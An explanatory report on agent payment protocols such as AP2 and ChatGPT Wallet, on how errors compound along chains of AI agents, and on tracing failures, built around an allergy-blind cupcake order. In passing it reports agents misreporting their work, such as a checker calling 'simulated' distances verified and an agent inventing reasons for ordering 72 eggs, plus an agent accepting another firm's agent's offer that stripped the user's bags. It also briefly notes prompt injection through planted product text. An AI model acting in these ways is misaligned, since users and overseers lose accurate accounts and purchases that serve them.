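AP2 has two types of mandate. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The *payment mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and the credential provider, the card network and the processor check it. The merchant signs the basket, and software computes a hash from it, a short string that identifies the basket. Both mandates carry this hash, which links them, so a thief who steals a payment mandate can't use it to pay for a different basket.

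Each type of mandate can also be closed or open. A closed mandate names a specific basket or payment, while an open one sets limits within which the agent chooses later.

### Human present and human not present

When the user is there to approve the purchase, AP2 calls the mode "human present". The purchase then runs as follows.

1. The shopping agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs it.
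2. The trusted surface shows the basket and the payment to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its basket, and the processor checks the payment. Each then returns a signed receipt.

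In the "human not present" mode, the user approves open mandates before leaving. The agent must first state its interpretation of the user's request, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task; the sample mandates last one hour. Once the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies receive the open and closed mandates together and check whether the purchase fits the limits in the open ones.

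This would help in the shirt case. A merchant that follows AP2 must receive a checkout mandate before it completes an order, so a token approved weeks earlier would no longer be enough. A user who had asked only for a search would not have signed a checkout mandate.

AP2 lets merchants accept a signature from a trusted agent provider in place of the user's own. The provider signs with its key after getting the user's approval, and the merchant relies on the provider's software to have asked for it. This is probably easier to roll out, since users don't need their own keys, but it requires more trust in the company whose agent has just malfunctioned.

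### What code checks and what a model decides

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker, because a model can follow instructions that somebody has planted in text it reads, such as a product description. AP2 assumes that developers can't prevent these attacks, known as prompt injection. Ordinary code therefore handles the signatures, hashes and approval screen, and checks each purchase against its limits.

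The model does the work that code can't, which is determining what the user wants, searching the shops and picking the products. It also normally drafts the mandates, because under AP2 the shopping agent assembles their contents. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out the user's task.

Code can only enforce limits that AP2, or someone extending it, has defined. For payments, the limits include a price range, the permitted cards and payees, a time window and a running budget. For baskets, AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits. One lists the allowed merchants, and the other, called line items, lists acceptable product codes and the quantity required.

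A program can get the quantity check wrong because one product may satisfy more than one requirement. Suppose a mandate requires eight cupcakes that may be vanilla or chocolate and another eight that must be vanilla, and the basket holds eight of each flavour. A badly written program might count the vanilla cupcakes towards the first requirement, have none left for the second and wrongly reject the basket.

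AP2 suggests solving this as a *maximum flow* problem. The program treats each requirement as a source of units, which it can send only to matching products and only up to the quantity of each in the basket. It then finds the largest number of units it can send. The basket passes if that number equals both the total the mandate requires and the total in the basket. Here all three are 16, since the chocolate cupcakes can fill the first requirement and the vanilla ones the second. An extra item, such as a candle, would raise the basket's total to 17, and the basket would fail.

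According to the documentation, limits like these ensure that even a manipulated agent's "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded". That is true only of impacts that somebody has written a limit for. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A payment limit can cover the price, but there is no field for closeness to the stage. An agent would have to turn that requirement into a list of acceptable ticket codes, and the software would enforce the list whether or not those seats were close.

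A few rules also depend on the agent following them. A shopping agent must not present an open mandate for a second basket until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Otherwise it could place two £74 orders, each of which would pass a check against an £80 limit. AP2 permits the credential provider, the network and the processor to refuse overlapping mandates, but doesn't require them to.

### The birthday order under AP2

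Suppose the party app adopts AP2 in its human-not-present mode and adds an approval screen. The app produces the picture and the list as before. The agent then looks up the bakery's product code for iced cupcakes, which a line-items limit requires, and drafts two open mandates. The parent sees "16 iced cupcakes from the bakery, under £80, today" and touches the fingerprint sensor.

The agent fills the basket, the bakery signs it, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The checks come out like this:

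| Check | Limit in the open mandate | Actual order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The bakery | The bakery | Pass |
| Products and quantity | 16 of the iced cupcake code | 16 of that code | Pass |
| Amount | At most 7,999 pence | 7,400 pence | Pass |
| Time | Within one hour | After ten minutes | Pass |
| Signatures and hashes | Must be valid and match | Valid and matching | Pass |

The bakery returns a receipt with the status "Success", and 16 almond cupcakes arrive.

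No check failed, because nobody had written "no nuts" as a condition that a machine could test. The £80 limit was preserved as a number in a field with a defined meaning. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of pence or cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50 for an amount in dollars. A developer who followed that example and wrote 80 could have set a limit of 80 pence instead of £80.

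The protocol now makes the vision model's miscount harder to correct. Once the parent has signed for 16 cupcakes, a basket with the correct 15 would fail, because the limit requires exactly 16.

In the human-present mode, the parent would approve the basket itself. AP2's sample basket contains a product code, a title, a price, a quantity and the shop's shipping and returns policies. A parent who read the title "Iced almond cupcakes" would probably stop the order, but if the bakery had called the product "Iced cupcakes", nothing on the screen would mention almonds.

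### Writing "no nuts" as a condition

AP2 allows developers to add new kinds of limit. Each needs a unique name, a description of its fields and an exact method of evaluation. A limit for allergies might look like this invented example:

```json
{
  "type": "checkout.excluded_allergens",
  "excluded": ["peanuts", "tree_nuts"]
}
```

The evaluation method could be short. For every product in the basket, the program reads the merchant's list of allergens. It rejects the basket if an excluded allergen appears, or if a product has no list at all. Without the second condition, a product with no list would count as safe.

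The bakery would also need to include allergen lists in the baskets it signs, and AP2 leaves the contents of a basket to whichever shopping protocol the companies use. If the bakery couldn't evaluate the limit, it could reasonably return AP2's "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the basket in person.

Developers could also use the existing limits. Before drafting the mandate, the agent could read the ingredients of each product and list only the codes of the nut-free ones. The bakery's code would then reject any other cupcake. This needs no new standard, but the order's safety would depend on a model reading the ingredients correctly.

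Both approaches work only if whatever drafts the mandate receives the allergy information. Adopting AP2 without passing on the parent's original message would document the order well, but the family would still get the wrong cupcakes.

Even a working allergen check would only compare the order with the bakery's declaration, which could be wrong. The check would still be an improvement, because the bakery would have signed a specific statement that somebody could later test against the recipe.

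### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that someone with a particular key approved a particular record and that nobody has changed the record since. If the key belongs to the agent's provider, the signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence than the user's own signature. A merchant's signature proves what the merchant offered.

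The FIDO Alliance now hosts AP2 alongside Verifiable Intent, a companion system from Mastercard and Google for proving to each company involved what the user approved. In the parent's case, the cryptography would verify that the parent approved a model's translation of what they wanted, and the signed record would leave out the allergy. That falls short of the claim by Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, that the approach turns a user's intent from an assumption into something people can verify cryptographically.

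Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every company delivers what the agent ordered.

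Wagman wants mandates to carry more of the user's purpose, including trade-offs and conditions for when the agent should check with the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would be fairly easy to check if airlines marked their fares consistently. "A hotel near the beach" could be written as a maximum distance. An allergy is easier to handle than most preferences because shops already have reason to know what is in their food. Some preferences will be hard to express this way, and an agent that asks about every one of them will be tiresome to use.

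In a dispute, AP2 also lets an investigator combine the signed mandates and receipts, confirm that they match and establish what the user and each company saw. In the birthday case, these records would show that the parent approved 16 iced cupcakes and the bakery supplied them. Unless the app had kept the original message elsewhere, the file would not mention the allergy, and the parent's complaint would look weaker than it is. The specification leaves open how long companies must keep the records and how anyone retrieves them.

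Version 0.2 of AP2 also doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents, though its designers consider it possible in principle to pass mandates from one agent to another. A shopping agent might hand part of a task to a second agent, for instance one that specialises in cakes. A self-assembled chain may need this kind of delegation, particularly on platforms like Alibaba's Qwen app, where several companies' agents work behind a single interface. If the cake agent placed the order under its own key, version 0.2 would provide no standard way to show that its authority came from the first agent.

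### What sways an agent's choice

A mandate that names a price and a few acceptable shops may allow hundreds of different baskets, and the model picks one. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested what influences that choice by placing shopping agents in a mock online store and randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they preferred. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favour those the platform endorsed. A seller that used an AI agent to make small changes to a product's description could gain substantial market share.

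*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model tested was strongly biased towards the first offer it received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. The numbers also come from artificial markets, where nobody loses anything from a bad purchase. Still, a bakery that replied first could win the birthday order over a nut-free bakery that replied a second later, and either order would satisfy the mandate.

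### Instant Checkout and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first attempt at letting people buy inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, 2025). It struggled to attract users, and OpenAI shelved it in 2026.

The second attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and that requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through agents that OpenAI calls dots. At first, it is available only to adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible card.

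Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that, after a one-time set-up of the card, every purchase begins with a screen showing the agent's proposed purchase, its price and the card to be charged. The user approves this with a face or fingerprint scan, and OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network waits until then to issue a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. This human-present arrangement would have given the parent a last look at the basket before the £74 left the account.

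Paying this way can still fail for reasons unrelated to the order. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that shops have spent years tuning their defences to stop automated checkout, and now have to distinguish welcome bots from unwelcome ones. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. Some companies block agents on purpose. Constantin names Amazon and United Airlines, and United has said it will stop agents from booking tickets.

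OpenAI expects that users will eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* describes similar plans from Visa and OpenAI, in which users could set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may use and decide when it needs approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. The companies did not yet know exactly what this would look like for users.

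Wagman thinks people will stop approving each purchase, and should, because an agent that needs approval is only "a faster checkout button". That fairly describes the convenience, but the limits in these plans concern money, shops, categories and time. None of them covers an allergy, so the approval screen would be the parent's last chance to catch the almonds.

### The UK pizza trial

In Britain, a trial announced on 27 November 2026 used bank transfers instead of cards. TrueLayer, a payments company, worked with the pizza chain Papa Johns and banks including Lloyds and NatWest in a testing programme run by the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. A customer links a bank account to their Papa Johns account and sets spending limits in the bank's app, for each merchant or over a period. Papa Johns' AI agent helps with the order and then requests the money. The bank checks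 every payment against the limits and declines any that exceed them. The customer can cancel the arrangement at any time.

TrueLayer also calls this permission a mandate, but it is a standing instruction to a bank about money and doesn't list any products. The bank's check would have passed the birthday order, just as the app's did.

The conversation before the payment may have been more useful. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card*, reports that the customers told the agent about the occasion and their dietary requirements, and confirmed an order of nine mini margheritas before it requested payment. TrueLayer's announcement mentions neither detail. If the account is right, the requirements went to the seller, which knows its ingredients, without passing through a picture or a second company.

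That advantage comes with a conflict of interest, because the agent belonged to Papa Johns. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, calls such an agent "a sales channel with better manners". A seller's agent can answer a question about nuts, but the seller has little reason to let it recommend a competitor.

Few people buy anything through an independent agent yet. Neely reports that Uber told investors such agents accounted for four rides and about 500 Uber Eats orders in one week around Halloween. That was fewer than two in a million of the roughly 320 million rides and orders that week.

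## How errors grow along a chain

The birthday order passed through four steps, and any of them could have gone wrong. Suppose each step gives a correct output 95% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance that all four are right is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%. For a chain of 20 steps, it is about 36%. If each of n steps is right with probability p, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ.

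A check after every step that catches and repairs 80% of the errors lowers the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, which makes a large difference in a long chain.

| Chance that each step is right | All 4 steps right | All 20 steps right | Length at which fewer than half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% (95% plus the check) | 96% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 693 steps |

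The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5 for n, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, rounded up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on a short test gains only 0.9 percentage points, but it can complete tasks about ten times as long.

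The table assumes the check never damages correct outputs. If it damaged 1% of them, the figure for 20 steps would drop from 82% to about 67%.

The formula also counts only the mistakes a step makes with the input it receives. The party app left the allergy out of the list on every run, so all four steps could each score 100% and the almond cupcakes would still arrive.

### Why real chains depart from the formula

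The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant and that later steps never correct earlier errors. Real chains break all three assumptions, so their overall error rate can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Neumann and Singh (2026) write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the parts of a system can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects.

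Later steps can repair earlier errors if they have other information to go on. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting factual errors in questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, including a straight sequence, a vote and a debate. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when the error went to a single agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it went to every agent through their shared input.

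Agents with clean information could apparently correct or outvote one that had been misled. The arrangement of the agents also mattered. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% with rounds of feedback. The party app has little of this protection, because only the vision model receives the picture and no later step can recount the cupcakes.

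Shared weaknesses can make a chain succeed more often than the formula predicts, but they also weaken its checks. If every step failed on the same 5% of requests, the other 95% would get through the whole chain. A checker built on the same model as the step it checks, however, is likely to accept some of the same mistakes. If it caught 20% of errors instead of 80%, the success rate over 20 steps would be 44% instead of 82%. Zhao and colleagues' telephone games suggested that buying the checker from another supplier may help only partly.

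A model's own mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A text model learns largely by predicting how a text continues, and a likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

### Testing for self-reinforcing errors

To measure self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

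The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when the record was clean, so its length alone wasn't the problem, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain the difference.

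This matters most for an agent that works through a long task with its whole history in its input. The party app calls each model separately with only a short input, so the model has less of its own earlier output to copy. Limiting the history to recent turns also helped in the experiment, but it could cut out an earlier instruction such as "no nuts".

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of tool calls. At each step, a model had to choose a tool according to whether a number was odd or even, then pass the number on. In one condition the researchers supplied a correct history, and in the other the model continued from its own results. On chains of six calls, a small Llama model made 57% of its calls correctly with the correct history, but only 18% with its own. Its earlier mistakes therefore reduced its accuracy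 by about 69% in relative terms. For a second small model, the reduction was 68%.

The scoring behind those figures gave a model no credit after an error. Each tool transformed the number using constants hidden from the model, so after an error the model couldn't work out the expected value. Noorain and colleagues rescored the same answers, giving credit for correctly continuing from the number the model actually had. By this measure, the two models were only 15% and 32% less likely to make a correct call after an error, with wide margins of uncertainty. Most of the loss in the original scores came from correct steps applied to a wrong number. The bakery agent also worked correctly from a wrong number when it ordered exactly the 16 cupcakes on its list.

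### Do chains fail more often?

The evidence that chains fail more often is mixed. People often confuse this complaint with another, that chains' failures are harder to notice.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The single agent completed 46.6% of tasks, about the same as teams with a coordinator (46.3%) and teams that debated (47.7%). Teams whose members worked separately, with a program joining their answers, completed 37.0%.

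The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial research, where agents could look into separate questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. One team split a simple crafting job among an agent that looked up the recipe, one that checked the inventory and one that did the crafting, though only the last was necessary.

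The paper also reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the volume of text in the agents' records. The separate agents failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as the single agent (63% compared with 53%). Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, their measure of error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

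*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures in 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks into 14 types, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). In an earlier version with just over 200 traces, about 42% of failures concerned the specification of the task or the agents' roles, 37% misalignment between agents, and 21% checking, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These figures can't show whether a single agent would have failed less, but they suggest that much of the trouble lies in what agents are told and what they tell each other, which a developer can change without a better model.

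Hand-offs between companies may change this pattern. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that have different owners and keep their information private. Some problems from the earlier list, such as repeating a finished step, don't arise in the same way. Failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of a task become more serious problems. For example, if the bakery had its own agent, that agent could ask the party app about allergies, but a plain order for 16 cupcakes would give it no reason to ask.

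### Failures that are harder to notice

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested the second complaint more directly with a four-step chain that wrote financial reports. A "researcher" model copied figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "writer" turned these into prose, and a "reviewer" checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first step. They asked another model, GPT-4o, to look for suspicious claims in the output of each step, without giving it the correct answers.

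GPT-4o caught 72.0% of the altered figures in the first output, 60.4% in the second, 53.2% in the third and 50.9% in the last. One of the paper's examples shows why detection fell. Boeing's costs of $63.1 billion were changed to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculated an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributed the rise to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer praised the reasoning. The error was then harder to catch because the report's trend and explanation were consistent with the wrong figure.

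The drop may overstate how well the errors were hidden, because a judge can't flag a figure that is no longer in the report. In a later experiment with a different model, about 39% of the altered figures disappeared without any checking. Still, the biggest drop came at the first hand-off, where raw figures became calculations, and the example gives a plausible explanation for that.

Larger errors are also easier to notice. Models found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, because a profit margin that jumps by 30 points looks absurd, while a cost that is 13% too high is plausible. A count of 16 cupcakes instead of 15 is about 7% too high and looks normal for a party of 12 children.

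In other cases, the record contains a warning but no agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Claude, to read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors typically entered about 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. When an agent misread an observation, as in the birthday count, the error took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for invented facts, though only ten runs involved misreadings.

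All of these runs had failed, so the sample leaves out any run in which an agent noticed a problem and fixed it. A reader who already knows that a run failed can also spot contradictions more easily. The study is therefore better evidence that warnings go unused in failed runs than that agents generally ignore them.

Reducing failures and making them easier to spot can be separate goals. Out of 1,000 birthday orders, the 95% chain would get about 185 wrong, and the same chain with the 80% check would get about 39 wrong. But all 39 would contain an error that had already passed a check, so those errors would probably be harder to spot than the typical error among the 185.

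### How a guess of 16 becomes a fact

A vision model doesn't have to be certain of a count to report it. Suppose that its calculations gave a probability of 50% to 16 cupcakes, 40% to 15 and 10% to other numbers. These figures are invented, but a text-producing model does calculate probabilities for possible next pieces of text, and the program then selects one. Here it selects 16, and the hand-off to the agent contains:

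`{"item": "cupcakes, white icing", "quantity": 16}`

The agent would have received the same message if the model had been 99.9% confident. It doesn't have the picture to check, so it treats the number as part of its instructions. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a problem with the connections between components, because the next component uses an output as a premise without receiving the doubt attached to it. *Lost in Communication* calls this loss "vanishing uncertainty".

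The list, the basket, the payment record and the receipt all show 16, but the number in the last three came from the list, so the four records together are no better evidence about the picture than the list alone. Their agreement still looks like confirmation, and good spelling and tidy formatting add to that impression. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy.

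Uncertainty can also change the route of a self-assembled chain. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) examines agents that extract information from PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Doubtful information in these workflows can affect how agents divide a task and where they send each part. An agent that misread a menu as vegan might search a different set of shops, and its later results would not show that the menu had been misread.

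The app could pass the doubt along by adding a second field, such as `"confidence": 0.5`. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes systems that attach confidence values to agents' messages, so that later agents can decide how much weight to give each message. It also describes systems in which agents state their remaining doubts before a final judgement. For confidence values to be useful, they have to be *calibrated*, which means that about half of the counts the model reports with 50% confidence should be right. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* found that agents did better when they exchanged calibrated probabilities instead of actions alone, but the advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased.

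The receiving agent also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. For the birthday order, it might reasonably do nothing, because either 15 or 16 cupcakes will feed 12 children and, at £74 for 16, the extra one costs about £4.60. If the model's output showed that the count could be either 11 or 12, one child might go without, so it would be worth asking for a recount or ordering a spare.

A recount helps only if its errors are at least partly independent of the errors in the first count. If three counts were independent and each right 80% of the time, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. But if one cupcake has an odd shape that the model always counts as two, all three counts will be 16, and the app would then assign higher confidence to the same wrong answer.

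### Stronger models and automatic checks

For simple errors, the evidence largely supports the view that this problem is temporary, because models are improving and developers can add checks. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without written reasoning. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, at an accuracy of at least 80%. In Noorain and colleagues' much smaller study, the 27-billion-parameter model qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 steps on the same kind of task that the small models had failed. A developer who replaced an old vision model with a better one could expect fewer miscounts.

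Strong models can still be misled by wrong information from outside. Qwen3.5-122B, the largest model Yu and colleagues tested, was the most accurate in every arrangement when the input was clean. But in the six team arrangements, its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when all the agents received the same planted error. Its high starting point gave it more to lose, but a drop that large shows that accuracy on good inputs doesn't guarantee resistance to bad ones. Singh and Pawar's strongest detector caught 87% of altered figures in the first output. They projected that it would catch only 60% to 65% in the final report, but didn't test this.

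The 2026 experiments mostly used small, openly available or older models, so their error rates are probably higher than those of the best current systems. The experiments are more useful for comparing ways of building a chain.

Singh and Pawar's comparison of checks is the clearest example. With no checks, 60.7% of the altered figures survived to the final report. A check at the end only reduced this to 58.4%, while the same check after every hand-off reduced it to 16.2%. The comparison favours the hand-off checks, because no step followed the end check to correct the errors it flagged. The checker also compared the figures with reference values, which a developer would not always have. In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the next model did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

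Asking a model to check itself takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at each turn. This helped one family of models until the extra text filled their input. Another family hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

The information a check can compare matters more than the number of checks. Wang and colleagues used a model to label which safeguards could have addressed each failure. In 74% of runs, the labels included an independent judge that reads the unused evidence. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the figures show where to try them but don't measure how well they work.

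In the party app, a useful check would compare the count with the picture before the agent started shopping, preferably using a different vision model. The easiest check to write, comparing the finished order with the list, would miss the wrong count every time.

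## How to find the step that went wrong

In November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire reported that his AI agent had sent 72 eggs to his house. He had given it a photograph of his shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the conversation that Smith posted. The agent confirmed that it had put four cartons of 18 in the basket and added, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photograph. When Smith pointed out that his list had no such line, the agent wrote that it had added the eggs "without any reason".

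The story rests on one user's account and a screenshot. If it is accurate, the model that read the photograph might have returned a line that wasn't in it, the agent might have copied eggs from an earlier order, or the shop's page might have suggested them. Each fault needs a different repair. If the system had stored the text that the model returned, an investigator could have checked it for the word "eggs" and narrowed the search at once.

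An agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, whereas a conventional program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. The consequences of an agent's early bad decision may appear only many steps later. The birthday order, for example, produced no error message.

### What a trace has to contain

To reconstruct a run, an investigator needs each step's exact input as well as its output. For step 3 of the birthday order, where the vision model read the picture, a useful trace would include the following.

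| Item | Step 3 of the birthday order | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | The same code on every step of this order | Which records belong together |
| Time | Start and finish | Which step came first, and what the shop was selling then |
| Model and version | The exact release, not just the product name | Whether the supplier has since changed the model |
| Settings | For example, how much randomness the app allowed | How to repeat the call |
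| Exact input | The picture file and the app's standing instruction | What the model had to work with |
| Exact output | Cupcakes, white icing, 16 | Whether the answer fits the picture |
| Tool calls and replies | None here; the search, basket and payment in step 4 | What the shop offered and what the agent chose |

The trace needs the picture itself, because a description of the picture is the very thing in doubt.

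Developers often keep only the agents' outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hinders finding the step that caused a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, using a recorder between the agents and the model service to copy every request and reply. Experts marked the step responsible for each failure. An AI investigator that could search the complete trace chose the same step as the experts in about 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% when the researchers also removed information about the system, such as its design and the agents' instructions.

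The birthday order shows why inputs matter. A developer who read only the outputs would see a description mentioning "nut-free" cupcakes and, later, an order for almond ones, and could easily conclude that the agent had ignored the allergy. The input to step 4 would show that the agent never received that information.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software companies a common format for recording what their programs do. In this format, the record of a run is called a trace, and it consists of *spans*. Each span records the name, start time and end time of one operation. All the spans in a run have the same trace identifier, and a span can also include the identifier of the operation that triggered it, so an engineer can display the run as a tree.

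The project has been extending this format to generative AI. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, older tracing had standard records for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers a call to a model and names the span after the type of operation and the model requested. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds operations for agents.

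A developer can follow these conventions and still be unable to explain where the almonds came from. Greptime notes that prompts and answers are not recorded unless the developer turns recording on. That default is reasonable, because the parent's message contains a child's health information. With recording off, though, the trace might show which models the app called, how long they took, and that every call appeared to succeed, but not the words "no nuts" or the number 16.

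The format is also still changing. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reported that the conventions had no official release as of 21 August 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* says that recording tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format by default. Two parts of one chain may therefore use different names for the same thing. The order sent to the bakery can include the shared identifier, but the bakery's records stay with the bakery.

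### Why a rerun may not repeat the fault

If an investigator sends the parent's message again and the birthday order comes out right, they will have learned little about what went wrong the first time. The image generator starts from random noise, so it may draw 14 cupcakes this time, and the vision model may count them correctly. The bakery may also have sold out of the almond ones.

Saving the original picture and rerunning only the vision model removes some of this variation. The developer can also set the model's *temperature* to zero. This setting controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always select the most probable next piece of text. However, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that models running on a supplier's computers can give different answers even at temperature zero, and that some leading models no longer accept the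 setting.

One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. If the vision model finds 15 and 16 almost equally likely, other customers' requests could change which one it gives.

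Even software without a language model can be hard to replay. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which a fixed script replaced the model and tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state from an identical copy, using the same random seed, and compared what happened next with the original run. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 diverged from the original when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 diverged when it was 20%.

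The snapshots had left out how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 runs matched. Five copies restored from the same state had always matched one another, so a developer who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was working. The final scores never changed either, so checking them would also have missed the problem.

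### Changing one step and rerunning the rest

A developer who can rerun a chain reliably enough can test whether a step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to keep everything before the suspect step, replace that step, and rerun everything after it. If the chain then succeeds, the step was responsible.

In the birthday order, a developer could first change the vision model's count from 16 to 15. The agent would then buy 15 almond cupcakes for about £69, so the miscount explains the extra cupcake but not the nuts. Next, the developer could restore the 16 and add "customer requires: no nuts" to the list. If the agent then searches for nut-free cupcakes and buys those, the missing words caused the more serious fault.

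Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claims about why an agent failed should rest on tests like this, or on a method that researchers have checked against such tests. Someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. In the birthday trace, for example, the 16 is plainly wrong and comes before the bad order, but correcting it would leave the child in just as much danger.

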